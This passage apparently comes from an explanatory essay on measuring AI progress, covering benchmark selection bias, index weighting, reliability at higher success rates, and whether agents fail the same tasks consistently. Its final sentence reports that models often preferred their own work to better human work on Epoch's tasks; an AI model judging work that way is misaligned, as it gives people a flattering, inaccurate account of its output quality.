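Another objection is that benchmarks favour tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgement. If models also improve faster on clearly defined work, an index built mainly from such tasks will exaggerate progress on the rest.

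In the Remote Labor Index, agents attempt real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and audio work, and people rather than automatic graders judge whether a paying client would accept the result. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

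A model that scores well on most benchmarks still fails at five out of six freelance projects. But the success rate has risen sixfold, so the objection is stronger against claims about current ability than against claims that ability is rising. A score of 15.8% is also near the bottom of the S-shaped curve, where MATH scores were in 2021, so the early figures are a poor guide to how fast the rate will rise.

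Choosing more valuable tasks does not remove the problem of selection, because a model's ranking still depends on whose work the test includes. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields where it expects AI to have the most impact, such as chip design, biology and law. It deliberately left out other fields, including government and real estate. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but called it bad at software engineering. On Epoch's staff tasks, the same model scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

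Weighting the benchmarks in an index involves a similar choice. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves would give it twice the influence on their scale without adding any information. They respond that users can pick their own benchmarks and weights. This is useful to a company with a particular job in mind, but it does not produce one correct number for general progress.

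### Success half the time

The time horizon uses a 50% success rate, but most employers would want a much higher one. The formula shows how much shorter tasks must be for a model to reach higher rates. The table uses the earlier example of a two-hour horizon with a steepness of 0.6. The last column assumes that the horizon doubles every 4.1 months and the steepness stays the same.

| Required success rate | Longest task | Wait until it reaches two hours |
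|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | – |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 9 months |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 15 months |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 31 months |

If the curve's steepness stays fixed, a stricter reliability standard moves the trend line to a later date without changing its slope. Reliability is therefore a good objection to the claim that a model with a two-hour horizon can already replace someone on two-hour tasks, but a weaker objection to the claim that models will be able to do so fairly soon. The 99% row is the least certain because it depends on the far end of the curve, where a few faulty tasks could make 99% reliability impossible for any model.

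An average success rate also doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time. Mercor had agents attempt each of a set of office tasks four times. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, completing 56.3% of the tasks on all four runs. Its average success rate on a single run would be 56.3% if it always passed or always failed a given task, and about 87% if its failures were spread randomly across tasks and runs. Mercor saw some models search carefully for information on one run and not look for it at all on another.

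The pattern of failures affects how useful a model is. If a model always fails at the same tasks, an employer can learn which ones to keep for people. If the failures are random, someone has to check everything, although running the model several times may help if a correct answer is easy to recognise. Software can often be checked by running tests. For a research plan, telling a good answer from a bad one may take nearly as much skill as writing a good one. On Epoch's tasks, the models often preferred their own work to better work by people.
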